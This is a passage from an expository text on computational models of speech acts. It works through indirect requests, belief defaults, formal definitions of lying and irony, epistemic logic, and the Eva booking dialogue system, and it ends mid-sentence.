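R lowers the rating of a plan if it includes an action that the agent can't do, or one whose effects already hold or aren't wanted. So if H asks a question whose answer she obviously knows, R should suspect that she wants more than the answer.

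### Lifting a rule

These rules tell R only what H wants. For a request, R has to conclude that H intends R to recognise what she wants. Perrault and Allen get the extra rules by putting B_R I_H in front of both halves of each rule they already have:

- **Simple rule:** if B_R I_H x, then plausibly B_R I_H y.
- **Lifted rule:** if B_R I_H B_R I_H x, then plausibly B_R I_H B_R I_H y.

For example, the simple action-to-effect rule lets R infer "H wants the room warmer" from "H wants me to shut the window". The lifted rule lets R infer "H wants me to see that she wants the room warmer" from "H wants me to see that she wants me to shut the window".

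The justification for the lifted rules is that people know how others reason. If H knows that R will infer from her wanting x that she wants y, she can show R that she wants x and rely on R to infer the rest. But she may also foresee the inference without intending it. Someone who asks a clerk about the last train home can expect the clerk to realise that she wants to leave town, but she may not be trying to tell the clerk that. This is the side-effect problem, and it is one more reason to treat the rules' conclusions as guesses.

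When H asks R, "Can you tell me the secret?", R first recognises a question about whether it can. In the table, "able" means that R can tell H the secret, and "tell" means that R does so.

| Rule | Simple version | Lifted version |
|---|---|---|
| Action to effect | B_R I_H (H knows whether able) | B_R I_H B_R I_H (H knows whether able) |
| Knowing whether to wanting it so | B_R I_H able | B_R I_H B_R I_H able |
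| Precondition to action | B_R I_H tell | B_R I_H B_R I_H tell |

Under the simple rules, R ends up guessing that H wants to be told, so telling her would be help she hadn't asked for. Under the lifted rules, R ends up believing that H intends it to recognise that she wants it to tell her. B_R I_H tell is the body of a REQUEST, so one more step gives the conclusion that H has requested the secret. Perrault and Allen write out both chains for "Do you know the secret?" The steps there are much the same, because R has to know the secret to tell it.

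As with the window, the difference matters most when R can't help. Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* gives the example of someone asking a station clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" A clerk who can't say may simply answer no if this is just a question, but should also give the passenger a reason if it is a request for the time.

The question has a third reading that the method can't find. If both people know that H already knows the secret, "Do you know the secret?" may be H's offer to tell R the secret if R doesn't know it. To recognise the offer, R would need to represent an action that depends on a condition.

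Perrault and Allen have R try the lifted rules first because they assume that hearers attribute an intention whenever they can. R falls back on the simple rules if the lifted ones lead to an unlikely plan or to several mutually exclusive conclusions. The second condition makes sense because H can't expect R to pick the right conclusion if R could just as easily pick another.

### Asking for the salt

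Suppose H and R are at the table, and both can see that R has the salt. H asks, "Do you have the salt?" The one precondition for passing the salt is having it.

| Line | Formula | How R gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H makes a surface request that R tell her whether it has the salt | Grammar |
| 2 | B_R I_H B_R I_H (R tells H whether R has the salt) | Action to effect |
| 3 | B_R I_H B_R I_H (H knows whether R has the salt) | Action to effect, lifted |
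| 4 | B_R I_H B_R I_H (R has the salt) | Knowing whether to wanting it so, lifted |
| 5 | B_R I_H B_R I_H (R passes H the salt) | Precondition to action, lifted |
| 6 | B_R I_H (H requests that R pass the salt) | Body to action |

R could have applied the body-to-action rule at line 2 and concluded that H was only asking a question. But H can see the salt and would learn nothing new from the answer, so R gives that reading a low rating. At line 4, the twin rule would suggest that H wants R not to have the salt. Not having it isn't a precondition of passing or reaching anything, so R can't take that inference any further.

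Line 4 looks odd because H seems to intend something she knows is already true. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention rules this out. Perrault and Allen use a looser notion, "want", under which anyone who wants an action done also wants its preconditions to hold, including those that already hold. A program built on the stricter definition couldn't use this chain without some changes.

"Can you reach the salt?" takes two more steps to interpret. H wants R to be able to reach the salt, so she wants R to reach it, and so she wants R to have it. The remaining steps are the same as before. "Is the salt near you?" can be interpreted in a similar way, because being near the salt is a precondition of reaching it.

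### Why "Do I want the salt?" doesn't work

"I want the salt" is a statement, so R starts from the interpretation that H intends it to believe she wants the salt. On Perrault and Allen's account, she is relying on that belief to make R want her to have the salt. R then has to plan how to get it to her. Passing it is the obvious way, and H can count on R to see that, so R concludes that she intends it to pass the salt. This step uses another kind of lifted rule, in which H relies on how R makes plans as well as how R recognises them.

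"Do I want the salt?" can't be a request. Perrault and Allen argue that this is because it makes no sense as a question, since people don't find out what they want by asking someone else. Teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania generalize this into the rule that a speaker can perform an indirect speech act only by first performing a successful direct one.

That needs some care, since H already knows the answer to "Do you have the salt?" as well. The difference seems to be that H might need to ask on another occasion whether R has the salt, but she would probably never need R to tell her whether she wants it, unless she were asking for advice about the soup.

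The rules give another explanation. R can infer "H intends that she want the salt" from "Do I want the salt?" But wanting is a precondition only of one's own actions, so the chain of inference might lead to H reaching for the salt, but never to R passing it. "Does he want to pass the salt?", asked about someone across the table, fails for the same reason. "Do you want to pass the salt?" works because R must want to pass the salt before it will do so.

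Gordon and Lakoff (1971), in *Conversational postulates*, had offered a simpler theory that links each literal form directly to an indirect one. A sincere request has four conditions:

- The speaker wants the action done.
- The hearer can do it.
- The hearer is willing to do it.
- The hearer won't do it unless asked.

Only the first condition is about the speaker. A speaker can make a request by stating that condition ("I want you to pass the salt") or by asking whether one of the others holds ("Can you pass the salt?").

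This covers the common cases, but Perrault and Allen object that it doesn't explain why these forms work and others don't. It also misses "Is the salt near you?", which isn't about any of the four conditions, and "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt." One could add a postulate for each, but the list would keep growing. The postulates also treat requests separately from other speech acts, though some of those follow the same pattern. "I want you to know that the train is late" can inform someone that the train is late, but "Do I want you to know that the train is late?" can't. The planning account explains this because a speaker uses a request to get the hearer to act and an INFORM to get the hearer to know something, and she can do either by saying that she wants the result.

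### The cold room

Perrault and Allen mention that "It's cold here" can work as a request to close the window, but they don't derive it. Their other rules are nearly enough to do so, and they introduce the missing step for the sentence about John. Under that rule, if H intends R to believe q, and R thinks H expects R to take q as implying p, then H may intend R to believe p.

With that rule, R can reason as follows.

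| Line | R believes that H intends R to recognise that she intends... | How R gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R to believe that it is cold | From her statement |
| 2 | R to believe that she wants the room warmer | "It is cold" implies "H wants it warmer" |
| 3 | R to want the room warmer | Her wish is meant to influence R |
| 4 | R to want to close the window | R's own planning |
| 5 | R to close the window | Wanting to doing |
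| 6 | (H has requested that R close the window) | Body to action |

From line 2 on, this is the same chain as for "I want the salt". Most of the difficulty is in getting to line 2. R needs to believe that H expects it to take the cold as a reason to want warmth. That is a fair assumption if she is sitting in a draught in a thin shirt, but not if she is showing a visitor round her wine cellar. R can't work out from the rules which situation it is in, so somebody has to supply that knowledge.

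Line 4 is also doubtful, because R could turn up the heating or fetch a blanket instead of closing the window. If these actions are all equally good, they share the rating, and R has no reason to think that H meant one in particular. R can still fall back on the simple rules, infer that H would like to be warmer, and help her. Perrault, Allen and Cohen point out in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* that a helpful hearer may close the window even after taking the remark literally.

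If the speaker says "Please, it's cold in here," the sentence has to be a request. "It's cold in here, please" sounds wrong, though "Can you close the window, please?" is fine. The linguist Jerrold Sadock observed that "please" can open any sentence that conveys a request, but can close only those that are also literally requests, including questions, which are requests to inform. Perrault and Allen admit that they can't explain this restriction, but R could still use an opening "please" as a clue.

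### The railway clerk

Allen used this method in a program that played an information clerk at a railway station. It took simple English sentences and returned the speech acts it recognised and their content. Perrault and Allen report that it could handle all the examples in their paper, including eight ways to ask when a train leaves, from "When does the train leave?" to "Do you want to tell me when...".

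The station setting made the job easier, because the clerk could assume that every passenger wanted either to board a train or to meet one. While Allen was still building the program, Perrault and colleagues described what the clerk could do with this assumption. If a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, the clerk can add the gate, since a passenger who wants to board will need it. The clerk can also interpret a fragment like "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The station is in Toronto, so only departing trains have a different destination, which means the passenger wants to board. She already knows the time but probably not the gate, so a good answer is "Gate 8".

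"When is the Windsor train?" fits both expectations, because the passenger could be travelling to Windsor or meeting someone from there. The clerk then forms the goal of finding out which and asks, "The train to Windsor?" R could do the same with the cold room and ask, "Shall I close the window, or would you like the heating on?"

The method also distinguishes sentences that look almost identical. "Do you know that the Rapido is late?" can be a way of telling someone that the train is late, but "Do you believe that the Rapido is late?" can only be a question. With "know", the twin rule would have H intending R to recognise that she wants the train to be late without R believing it. That plan defeats itself, because R would learn of the delay by recognising it. R therefore concludes that H wants it to know about the delay, and interprets the utterance as an INFORM. With "believe", H might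 want R to believe that the train is late or not to believe it. R has no reason to favour either reading, so it takes the question literally.

Perrault and Allen's evidence consists of examples they chose themselves, and they give no success rate for conversations with real passengers. The examples do show that a few general rules can produce a wide range of indirect forms, which was their main claim.

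### Too many inferences

Outside the station, R would have many more goals to consider. Every remark sets off several chains of inference, and each chain can branch at every step, so R's interpretation depends nearly entirely on the ratings. Perrault and Allen say whether each consideration should raise or lower a rating, but they have no general way to decide by how much. Designers have to set the weights by hand, and Perrault and Allen acknowledge that controlling the inferences needs much more research. Later researchers mostly replaced such weights with probabilities.

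They give an example in which the lifted rules fail. An employer tells a room full of job candidates that she wants to know how many of them can write a sorting program, then asks each one, "Can you write a sorting program?" The rules would treat her question as a request to write one. To avoid that, a program interpreting her question has to give more weight to her announced goal than to the chain of inferences that leads to a request.

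The preference for lifted rules seems risky for a household robot. People who walk up to an information desk nearly always want something, so it makes sense for a clerk to look for requests. People at home also chat, complain and think aloud. A robot that attributed an intention whenever it could would often mistake these remarks for requests and do things no one wanted, such as closing a window.

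### Phrases that seem to need no inference

The method also infers too many requests. "Can you reach the salt?" and "Are you able to reach the salt?" are the same question, as is a formal version that begins "I hereby ask you to tell me", so R derives a request from each. Yet only the "Can you" version is normally a request. Perrault and Allen concede this, but they see no obvious way to make R stop the chain early for the other two without making the ratings depend on the wording. Gordon and Lakoff's postulates have the same problem.

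Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, proposes that speakers may intend the literal question seriously or only as a formality. Someone who hears "Do you know the time?" can answer "Yes, I do. It's six" in the first case and just "It's six" in the second. The literal meaning is present in both cases, so R should keep it. Sadock suggested instead that "Can you reach the salt?" is an idiom that simply means "Pass the salt," but then it would be strange to answer "Yes" before passing it, and people do.

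Hinkelman and Allen, in *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity*, combine convention with planning. In their system, patterns of wording, such as the sentence's mood and the verb's form, suggest a range of speech acts. Reasoning about plans then removes the ones that don't fit the situation. Longer inference is still available, but familiar phrases don't need it. "Can you pass the salt?" can thus be a typical request while "Are you able to pass the salt?" is not.

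Cohen and Levesque's stored lemmas would also save R time with familiar phrases, but they don't explain the contrast, since R could derive the same lemma for "Are you able to". In *Explicit Indirection*, Lepore and Stone doubt that judgments about "Can you pass the salt?" simply reflect this sort of reasoning.

Perrault and Allen expected an efficient program to skip most of the inference steps, and offered the full chains as a standard for checking its answers. That seems reasonable. Reasoning about plans can explain why so many indirect requests mention the hearer's abilities and so few ask about the speaker's wishes, but not why English speakers settled on "Can you" rather than "Are you able to". R will have to learn that as it learns vocabulary.

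*Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* takes its examples from collections of task dialogues instead of making them up. Its formalization covers questions that request either information or action. H's remark about the cold is a statement, so even this more recent formalization doesn't cover it.

### Using the rest of the conversation

So far R has interpreted each sentence by itself, using only its expectations about H's goals as context. Asher and Lascarides, in *Intentions and Information in Discourse*, also use how sentences fit together. Their example is "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." The speaker's goal in saying this depends on what the hearer already knows.

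| What R knows beforehand | What R infers |
|---|---|
| H wants to convince R that Bush will veto the bill | The remark about big business is her reason, so the bill must be bad for big business |
| H wants to convince R that Bush supports big business | The veto is her evidence, so again the bill must be bad for big business |
| The bill is bad for big business, but not what H wants | Bush's support for business would lead to a veto, so H wants R to believe that he will veto it |

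In the first two cases, R infers a fact about the bill from H's intention, and in the last case, R infers her intention from the fact.

Reasoning about intentions relies on what philosophers call the practical syllogism. If H wants something to be true, believes it isn't yet, and believes that a certain action would normally make it true, then she normally intends that action. R can apply this rule in reverse when it knows what H wants and hears what she says, inferring that she expects her words to achieve it.

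Asher and Lascarides then add a check. If H meant one sentence to support another, R must find a suitable connection between them, for instance that one causes the other or is evidence for it. Suppose H says instead, "George Bush is a weak-willed president. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." R knows that weak-willed presidents tend not to veto bills, and can't think of any fact that would make the connection work. So R must reject the idea that H meant the first sentence as a reason, even though that would have suited her goals. Perrault and Allen's rules have no such check.

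R can also use the connections to infer intentions that nobody states. Suppose H suggests going home by five, then adds that they could get to the hardware store before it closes, which would let them finish the bookshelves tonight. She has said only that they could go to the store. Asher and Lascarides have a rule that someone who intends an action and mentions what it will make possible normally intends that too. R can therefore infer the whole plan and reply that it has borrowed a saw from Jane, so they don't need to go to the store.

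This could help with the cold room. If H says "The window's open. It's cold in here", R can naturally infer that the open window is making the room cold, which suggests that her request is about the window and not the heating. If she says "It's cold in here. The forecast was right", R has good reason to take her remark as a comment on the weather.

Coherence reduces the number of rival interpretations but doesn't always leave just one. Asher and Lascarides acknowledge that their rules don't choose between different facts that would each make the connection work, and that they may need some kind of weights after all. They also consider the route from discourse to intentions much less well understood than the route from intentions to discourse.

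Asher and Lascarides (2001) discuss the conventional phrases in a later paper, *Indirect Speech Acts*. They argue that some utterances belong to two types of speech act at once, much as "book" can refer to an object and its contents in the same sentence. They also argue that a conventional form can block its paraphrases, as "went" blocks "goed". An established phrase like "Can you" keeps a hearer from treating a wordier equivalent as a request, even when the hearer could work out the request by reasoning.

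Asher and Lascarides treat types of speech act as relations between parts of a discourse. *The rhetorical relations approach to indirect speech acts* (2009) objects that only some speech acts are plausibly such relations, and that the theory conflicts with how common indirect speech is, even if an utterance can have two types. H's remark "It's cold in here" is an awkward case for the theory if nobody has spoken earlier in the evening, because R has no earlier sentence to connect it to and has to rely on the open window and what it knows about H.

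## Mistakes, lies and irony

R closed the window while H was in the kitchen. H comes back and says, "The window's open," but R believes it is closed. H may be mistaken, lying or joking, and R has to decide what to believe about the window and about her.

A planning program normally looks up the effects of an action, but it can't assume that H's statement will make R believe the window is open. Appelt and Konolige explain why in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*. R might think H is sincere and still not be convinced. It might change its mind or stop having a view. It might also decide that she is neither sincere nor well informed.

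Cohen and Perrault's INFORM has a weaker effect, B_R B_H open, and Perrault and Allen's surface statement has the effect B_R I_H B_R open. Appelt and Konolige reply that for any such formula, someone can find an utterance that doesn't make it true. *Conversation and Behavior Games in the Pragmatics of Dialogue* (Airenti, Bara and Colombetti, 1993) gives an example in which John asks exactly what Mary said, and Fred answers, "John is an incompetent." Fred is quoting Mary, so his answer doesn't express a belief that John is incompetent. Likewise, someone who says "The window's open" to test a microphone doesn't intend anyone to believe anything.

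### Keeping old beliefs by default

A default rule lets a program draw a conclusion unless something it already accepts rules that conclusion out. Perrault, in *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse*, favours such rules because they also cover ironical, indirect and insincere remarks, in which the speaker lacks the attitude that her sentence normally conveys. Appelt and Konolige set out the main rules of Perrault's theory. The first three are strict and the last two are defaults:

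- **Memory.** R remembers what it believed a moment ago.
- **Persistence.** If R remembers believing something, R still believes it.
- **Observation.** If R observes H doing something, R believes that she did it.
- **Statements.** If H says p, then by default H believes p.
- **Belief transfer.** If R believes that H believes p, then by default R believes p.

R can also apply a default inside an agent's beliefs. When H says "The window's open", R reasons as follows:

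1. R heard H, so it believes that she said the window is open.
2. Nothing suggests that she doesn't believe it, so B_R B_H open.
3. Belief transfer would now give B_R open. But R remembers believing that the window is closed, so it still believes that, and the default doesn't apply.

R concludes that H has made an honest mistake. If R had no earlier view about the window, step 3 would succeed and R would believe her.

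The theory also handles a lie that R doesn't detect. R ends up with the same beliefs as if H had told the truth. H expects R to believe her, but her own earlier belief persists, so she doesn't come to believe the lie herself, whereas she could under Cohen and Perrault's CONVINCE.

Suppose H has no idea whether the shop is open but tells R that it is. She expects R to believe her, so B_H B_R open-shop holds. She has no earlier belief to block belief transfer, so her own statement leads her to believe that the shop is open.

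Persistence also makes R impossible to correct. If the wind has blown the window open again and H is standing next to it, R should probably believe her, but under the strict rule it can't. If persistence were only a default, R could either change its mind or keep its old belief, and the theory provides no way to choose between the two.

Airenti and colleagues object to belief transfer itself, because people need a positive reason to adopt someone else's belief, not just the lack of a conflicting one. Lee and Wilks use trust as that reason in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*. Their program accepts another agent's belief only if it has no contrary belief and classes that agent as trustworthy.

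Appelt and Konolige fix this by arranging the evidence in layers, so that conclusions in a lower layer block defaults in a higher one. The strongest evidence goes in the lowest layer, and the defaults about speech go above it. R accepts what H says unless the lowest layer contains evidence that it is false, that she is lying, or that she isn't trying to communicate. A separate rule for speakers ensures that H's statement never changes her own view of what she says.

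If R's camera shows a closed window now, R's belief that the window is closed belongs in the lowest layer, and R concludes that H is mistaken. If R last looked an hour ago, a designer could put the memory above the speech defaults, so that what H says overrides it. The designer has to make that choice because the logic doesn't represent how good R's evidence is.

### Sincerity and expertise

Cohen and Levesque instead make R's conclusions depend on explicit conditions. The sincerity condition that kept "Go jump in the lake" from being a request has a precise definition, and there is a companion condition about expertise:

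- H is **sincere** about p if, whenever she has the goal that R believe p, she also has the goal that R know p.
- H is an **expert** about p, in R's eyes, if R believes p whenever it believes that H does.

Knowing p requires p to be true. A liar believes that p is false, so p is false in every future she can choose. She therefore can't have the goal that R know p, and she fails the sincerity condition. A speaker who is honestly mistaken meets the condition, because in the futures she has chosen, R believes p and p is true.

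Cohen and Levesque work through only imperatives, but the same method would apply to "The window's open." If R takes H to be sincere, it can rule out a lie and will normally conclude that she believes the window is open. R would adopt her belief if it treated her as an expert. But R believes that the window is closed, and axiom D forbids contradictory beliefs, so R must deny that she is an expert about this window.

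Both accounts classify H's remark as an honest mistake. With Perrault's defaults, R reaches this conclusion because R finds no reason to doubt her sincerity. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, R needs her sincerity as a premise. Appelt and Konolige add that some conditions in Cohen and Levesque's theory concern what an agent does not believe. A program would need an explicit record of these missing beliefs for every agent, which is hard to provide.

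Cohen and Levesque themselves adopted a default rule in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, which applies separately at each level of nesting. If R detects a lie, it doesn't conclude that H believes what she said. But if R thinks that H considers herself convincing, it can still conclude B_R B_H B_R B_H p, meaning R believes that H thinks R believes she was sincere.

### Why nobody can lie by announcing it

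If H says "I request you to close the window", she has made a request, but if she says "I lie to you that the window is open", she hasn't lied. Cohen and Levesque explain the difference by how they define assertions and lies. An assertion of p is, roughly, an attempt to make it common belief that the speaker believes p, and a lie is an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false.

Suppose H's sentence were true and she really was lying. R could take it in either of two ways:

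- R takes her at her word. R then concludes that she wants it to know that she is lying, and so to know that she doesn't believe the window is open. But to lie, she must be trying to make R think that she does believe it.
- R thinks that she doesn't want it to take her at her word. Then R doesn't recognise the intention that an assertion needs it to recognise, so she can't succeed in asserting anything.

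H can foresee both outcomes, so she can't be making the attempt that a lie requires. "I hint that" and "I insinuate that" fail in a similar way, because hinting and insinuating also depend on keeping something hidden. A request needs only an open attempt, and H knows what she is attempting.

### What counts as a lie

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reviews formal definitions and draws four requirements for a lie from the philosophical literature. The speaker must make a statement, address it to someone, believe it to be false, and intend to deceive. The statement need not be false, and the lie need not succeed. An estate agent who praises a poor floor to a customer has lied even if the customer is a carpenter who sees through it, but an agent who names an absurd price as a joke has not lied.

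Unlike lying, deceiving must succeed but needs no statement, so an agent can deceive a customer by dressing like an expert. An agent can also deceive with a true remark, for example by saying that the floor is shiny so that the customer will conclude that it is good.

The definitions mostly disagree about the intention. Write "says" for "H says p to R".

| Definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lie (O'Neill) | says and B_H not-p, which implies I_H B_R B_H p |
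| Lie (Sakama and colleagues) | says and B_H not-p and I_H B_R p |
| Intentional bullshit (Sakama and colleagues) | says and not B_H p and not B_H not-p and I_H B_R p |

Heidenreich prefers the second definition, because O'Neill's liar need only intend R to believe that she is sincere. But O'Neill's version better handles the student who gives the textbook's date for a battle in an examination, even though she thinks that date is wrong. She only wants the examiner, who already believes the date, to think that she believes it too, which seems dishonest enough to count as a lie.

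With O'Neill's intention, the four cases look like this:

| Case | What H believes | What H intends | What R believes if it understands her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | B_H p | I_H B_R B_H p | B_R p and B_R B_H p |
| Honest mistake | B_H p | I_H B_R B_H p | B_R not-p and B_R B_H p |
| Lie | B_H not-p | I_H B_R B_H p | B_R not-B_H p and B_R I_H B_R B_H p |
| Irony | B_H not-p | I_H B_R not-B_H p | B_R not-B_H p and B_R I_H B_R not-B_H p |

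H has the same beliefs and intentions in the first two cases, so R can tell them apart only by checking the window. R also can't infer from a detected lie whether p is true, because the liar may be wrong about the facts.

### Lie or joke?

It is pouring with rain, and H and R are about to go for a walk. H says, "What lovely weather." Both of them can see the rain, and R knows that H hates it. So R believes that H doesn't think the weather is lovely, which rules out an honest report and an honest mistake.

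In one version of the story, H knows that R has often heard her complain about rain, so she believes R won't think she likes this weather. Nobody can have a goal they believe is impossible, so she can't intend R to think that. R can conclude that she expects R to see that she doesn't mean what she says, so the remark is ironic.

In the other version, H has complained about rain only to a neighbour and doesn't know that R overheard. She is afraid that R will cancel the walk for her sake, so she wants R to think that she enjoys the rain. The remark is therefore a lie, and R has detected it.

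R could usually distinguish a lie from irony with the depth-three formula B_R I_H B_R p. It is true of most lies, because most liars want R to believe p itself, and false of irony. In this story, however, the formula is false in both versions, because H doesn't expect to change R's opinion of the weather. The versions differ only in what she wants R to believe about her own opinion, which takes four operators to express.

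The arrows in a possible-worlds model show why distinguishing the two versions takes a formula of depth four. Intentions have arrows too, which lead to the worlds where H's intentions come true. A formula of depth three can cover one of R's arrows, one of H's intention arrows and another of R's, but at the end of that path it can only test plain facts, such as whether the weather is lovely. Those facts can be the same in both versions. The versions differ in H's opinion in the worlds at the end of the path, and testing that opinion requires a fourth arrow.

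In *How to change a person's mind*, Field and Ramsay built a planner that can choose to be sarcastic. In one example, John and Sally have been bird-watching for hours and have seen nothing but pigeons, and Sally is fed up. When another pigeon lands, John tries to cheer her up by saying, "There's an albatross!"

The planner finds this remark using three rules. First, if John says something that he thinks Sally believes is commonly believed to be false, he expects her to see that he is openly breaking the convention against saying what one believes is false. Second, he expects her to find that funny. Third, he expects something funny to make her happy. In the notation used here, Sally believes that John doesn't believe it's an albatross, and that he intends her to believe that he doesn't.

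If Sally had glimpsed the pigeon but John thought she hadn't, he could have said the same words as a lie to impress her, rather than as a joke. She would still believe that he didn't believe the bird was an albatross, but she would also believe that he intended her to think he did.

Field and Ramsay also describe a bluff. A huge bird lands, and John, who isn't sure what it is, says "There's a dodo!" to impress Sally, who knows it's a buzzard. In their model, she concludes that John thinks they both believe it's a dodo, and that he is an unreliable source of information. She still thinks he means well, so she takes his bluff for an honest mistake.

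In *Cognitive pragmatics* (2011), Bara reports Morgan's objection that theories such as Grice's and Perrault's never explain why a hearer should take p to mean not-p instead of treating it as a lie. Bara answers that the speaker relies on a belief that she shares with the hearer and that conflicts with her words. Someone who arrives late and doesn't share that belief may take her remark seriously. This fits the two versions of the walk, since H can joke about loving the rain only if she thinks R knows she hates it.

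However, the formula for irony isn't a definition, because it also fits an actor on a stage, who intends the audience to realise that he doesn't believe his lines. An ironic speaker also doesn't always mean the opposite of what she says. In an example from Voltaire that Bara takes from Sperber and Wilson, two rival kings both celebrate victory after the same battle. Voltaire is mocking their claims, not saying that both kings lost. R can use the formula to recognise that H isn't lying, but still has to work out what she means.

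### Public and private announcements

Dynamic epistemic logic treats an announcement as an operation on a possible-worlds model. If someone truthfully and publicly announces p, we delete every world where p is false, along with the arrows to and from it. We then evaluate formulas in the smaller model as usual.

In the earlier four-world model, H considers only w2 and w3 possible. The window is open in both, but R has noticed this only in w2. Now R says, "I've looked at the window." We delete w3 and w4, where this is false. H's only remaining arrow leads to w2, where R believes that the window is open, so B_H B_R open is now true. R's statement is true, but it has given H a false belief about what R believes.

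A private announcement changes only some agents' arrows. Suppose H is on the phone to her sister and says, "I wish that window were shut." R hears this from the hall, but H thinks R is out in the garden. Before the call, R didn't know whether H wanted the window shut, so two worlds were enough: u1, where she did, and u2, where she didn't. To represent what R has overheard, we keep both and add a new actual world, u0.

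| World | Does H want the window closed? | R's arrows lead to | H's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (the actual world) | Yes | u0 | u1 |
| u1 | Yes | u1, u2 | u1 |
| u2 | No | u1, u2 | u2 |

R's only arrow from u0 leads back to u0, so R believes that H wants the window closed. H's arrow leads to u1, where R still considers u2 possible, so H believes that R doesn't know what she wants. R also believes that H believes this. We couldn't have deleted u2, because we need it to represent H's belief that R doesn't know. Each private event can add worlds in this way, so planning with such models takes a lot of computation.

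R believes that H intends the window to be closed (B_R I_H closed), but it has no reason to believe that H intends it to form this belief (B_R I_H B_R I_H closed), because H was talking to her sister. So R has not received a request and does not have to answer her. If R closes the window as a kindness, H might realise that it was listening. If H had secretly known that R was in the hall and had spoken so that it would hear, this would have been another case of hidden intentions, like the example of the puddle on the sill.

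Cohen and Levesque's default rule covers bystanders as well as the person addressed, but they assume that everyone knows who is listening and leave out unseen observers. Private announcements are designed for such cases.

### When the news conflicts with what R believes

Deleting worlds fails when someone hears news she had ruled out. Suppose a sensor on the window truthfully announces to both of them, "The window is closed." We delete w2 and w3, the only worlds H considered possible, so she has no arrows left and believes everything.

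One solution is to let agents ignore such news. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) describes a logic for sceptical agents, in which an announcement informs an agent only if she didn't already believe the opposite. Otherwise her beliefs stay the same, whether the announcement is true or a lie. So when H announces "The window's open", R keeps its belief that the window is closed. That matches Perrault's result about the window, but R also learns nothing about H, whereas with Perrault's rules it would have learned that she thinks the window is open.

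Belief revision lets R do more. Girlea, Amir and Girju (2014), in *Tracking Beliefs and Intentions in the Werewolf Game*, summarise a standard approach in which an agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. New information changes the ranking. Suppose R starts with the closed-window worlds on top and the open-window worlds just below. After H's remark, it has three options:

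- **Keep its belief.** R leaves the ranking alone, because it can see the window and H can't.
- **Suspend judgment.** R moves the best open-window worlds up to the same level as the closed ones, because either of them could be wrong.
- **Change its mind.** R moves the best open-window worlds to the top, because H is standing next to the window.

Appelt and Konolige wanted a theory to allow these outcomes. The ranking also helps H with the sensor's announcement. If she had ranked w1 and w4 as unlikely instead of ruling them out, she could fall back on them and believe that the window is closed. She still wouldn't know whether R had noticed.

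R should revise its beliefs about H in the same way, because a remark is evidence about the person who makes it. Girlea and colleagues model a party game in which villagers try to identify a werewolf among them. In their model, an accuser may be a villager who believes the accusation, or the werewolf, who doesn't believe it but thinks the accused player has become suspicious. The other players can keep both explanations in mind until further evidence rules one out.

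R can treat "The window's open" similarly, ranking an honest mistake as the most plausible explanation and a joke or a lie as less plausible. If H then grins, R can move the joke to the top. If she adds, "Sorry, I meant the one upstairs," R can drop all three explanations and check the upstairs window.

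## A dialogue system built on these formulas

Eva, the booking assistant that reasons with axioms K, D and 4, combines most of the methods described so far and talks to people in real time. An earlier prototype, which Cohen described in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018), already used a single planner for both physical actions and speech acts. Cohen and Galescu presented Eva in 2023, then wrote about it with Maayan Shvo in *An Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System using a Theory of Mind* (2024) and the journal article *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems* (2025).

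Here Eva is R and its user is H. Eva's plans consist mainly of persistent goals, each stored with its reason. I_a p stands for such a goal below, with the reason left out. When H speaks, R goes through five steps:

1. A neural parser turns H's words into a logical formula.
2. R infers what H is trying to achieve.
3. R adopts H's goal as its own, unless R has a conflicting goal.
4. R looks for obstacles to H's plan.
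5. R plans ways round them and carries out some of the plan, often by saying something.

The parser is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, with extra training. Developers generate stilted sentences from formulas, and people and programs rephrase them in natural English. The parser then learns to turn the natural sentences back into the formulas. Its output includes the surface speech act, so R can still work out whether a question was an indirect request.

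Developers also have to describe every action that R might reason about. For a vaccination, the description is roughly this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The patient has an appointment and is at the centre |
| Applicability conditions | The centre has vaccine, and the patient is eligible |
| Effect | The patient is vaccinated |

R can try to make a precondition true, for example by booking an appointment, but it can't do anything about an applicability condition. Whether a condition is a precondition or an applicability condition depends on the agent, since a vaccination centre could order more vaccine but R can't.

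### From a question to a plan

In Cohen and Galescu's sample dialogue, H begins by asking, "Are there any covid vaccination centers nearby?" R applies a chain of rules much like Perrault and Allen's. In the table, near(x) means that x is a nearby vaccination centre.

| What R takes H to want | Why |
|---|---|
| I_H (H knows whether there is an x such that near(x)) | This is the effect of a yes-or-no question |
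| I_H (there is an x such that B_H near(x)) | People who ask whether there is one usually want to know which |
| I_H (H is at the centre) | People ask where a place is in order to go there |
| I_H (H is vaccinated) | People go to a place to do what is normally done there |

R answers the literal question with "Yes", then names a pharmacy (CVS) and gives the route, which H will need if she is going there.

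Each inference makes the conclusion less certain, and H might be asking on behalf of a neighbour. R therefore lowers the probability with each rule it applies, and lowers it further when a rule suggests several possibilities. If the final probability is below 0.6, R adopts the goal of finding out whether it has guessed correctly:

I_R (R knows whether I_H (H is vaccinated))

So R asks, "Would you like to be vaccinated at a covid vaccination center?" Developers can change the threshold, currently 0.6, which determines how often R checks its guesses. Cohen and Galescu admit that getting reasonable probabilities would take a massive data collection effort.

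H says yes, so R looks for obstacles. R doesn't know whether CVS has any vaccine, but it believes that CVS knows, so it asks CVS instead of H. CVS says yes, and R believes the answer because it trusts CVS on this.

R also doesn't know whether H is eligible. When R doesn't know whether an applicability condition holds, it blocks the intention that depends on the condition and adopts the goal of finding out. R does no further planning for a blocked intention, so it doesn't work out how to carry out the action or ask for missing details. If the condition turns out to be true, R resumes planning. If it turns out to be false, R drops the intention and everything that depended on it. Blocking keeps R from annoying H by asking her to choose a date for an appointment she isn't eligible for.

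### "Why do you ask?"

To find out whether H is eligible, R asks, "How old are you?" H replies, "Why do you ask?" R takes her to have this goal, where reason(x) means that x is R's reason for asking her age:

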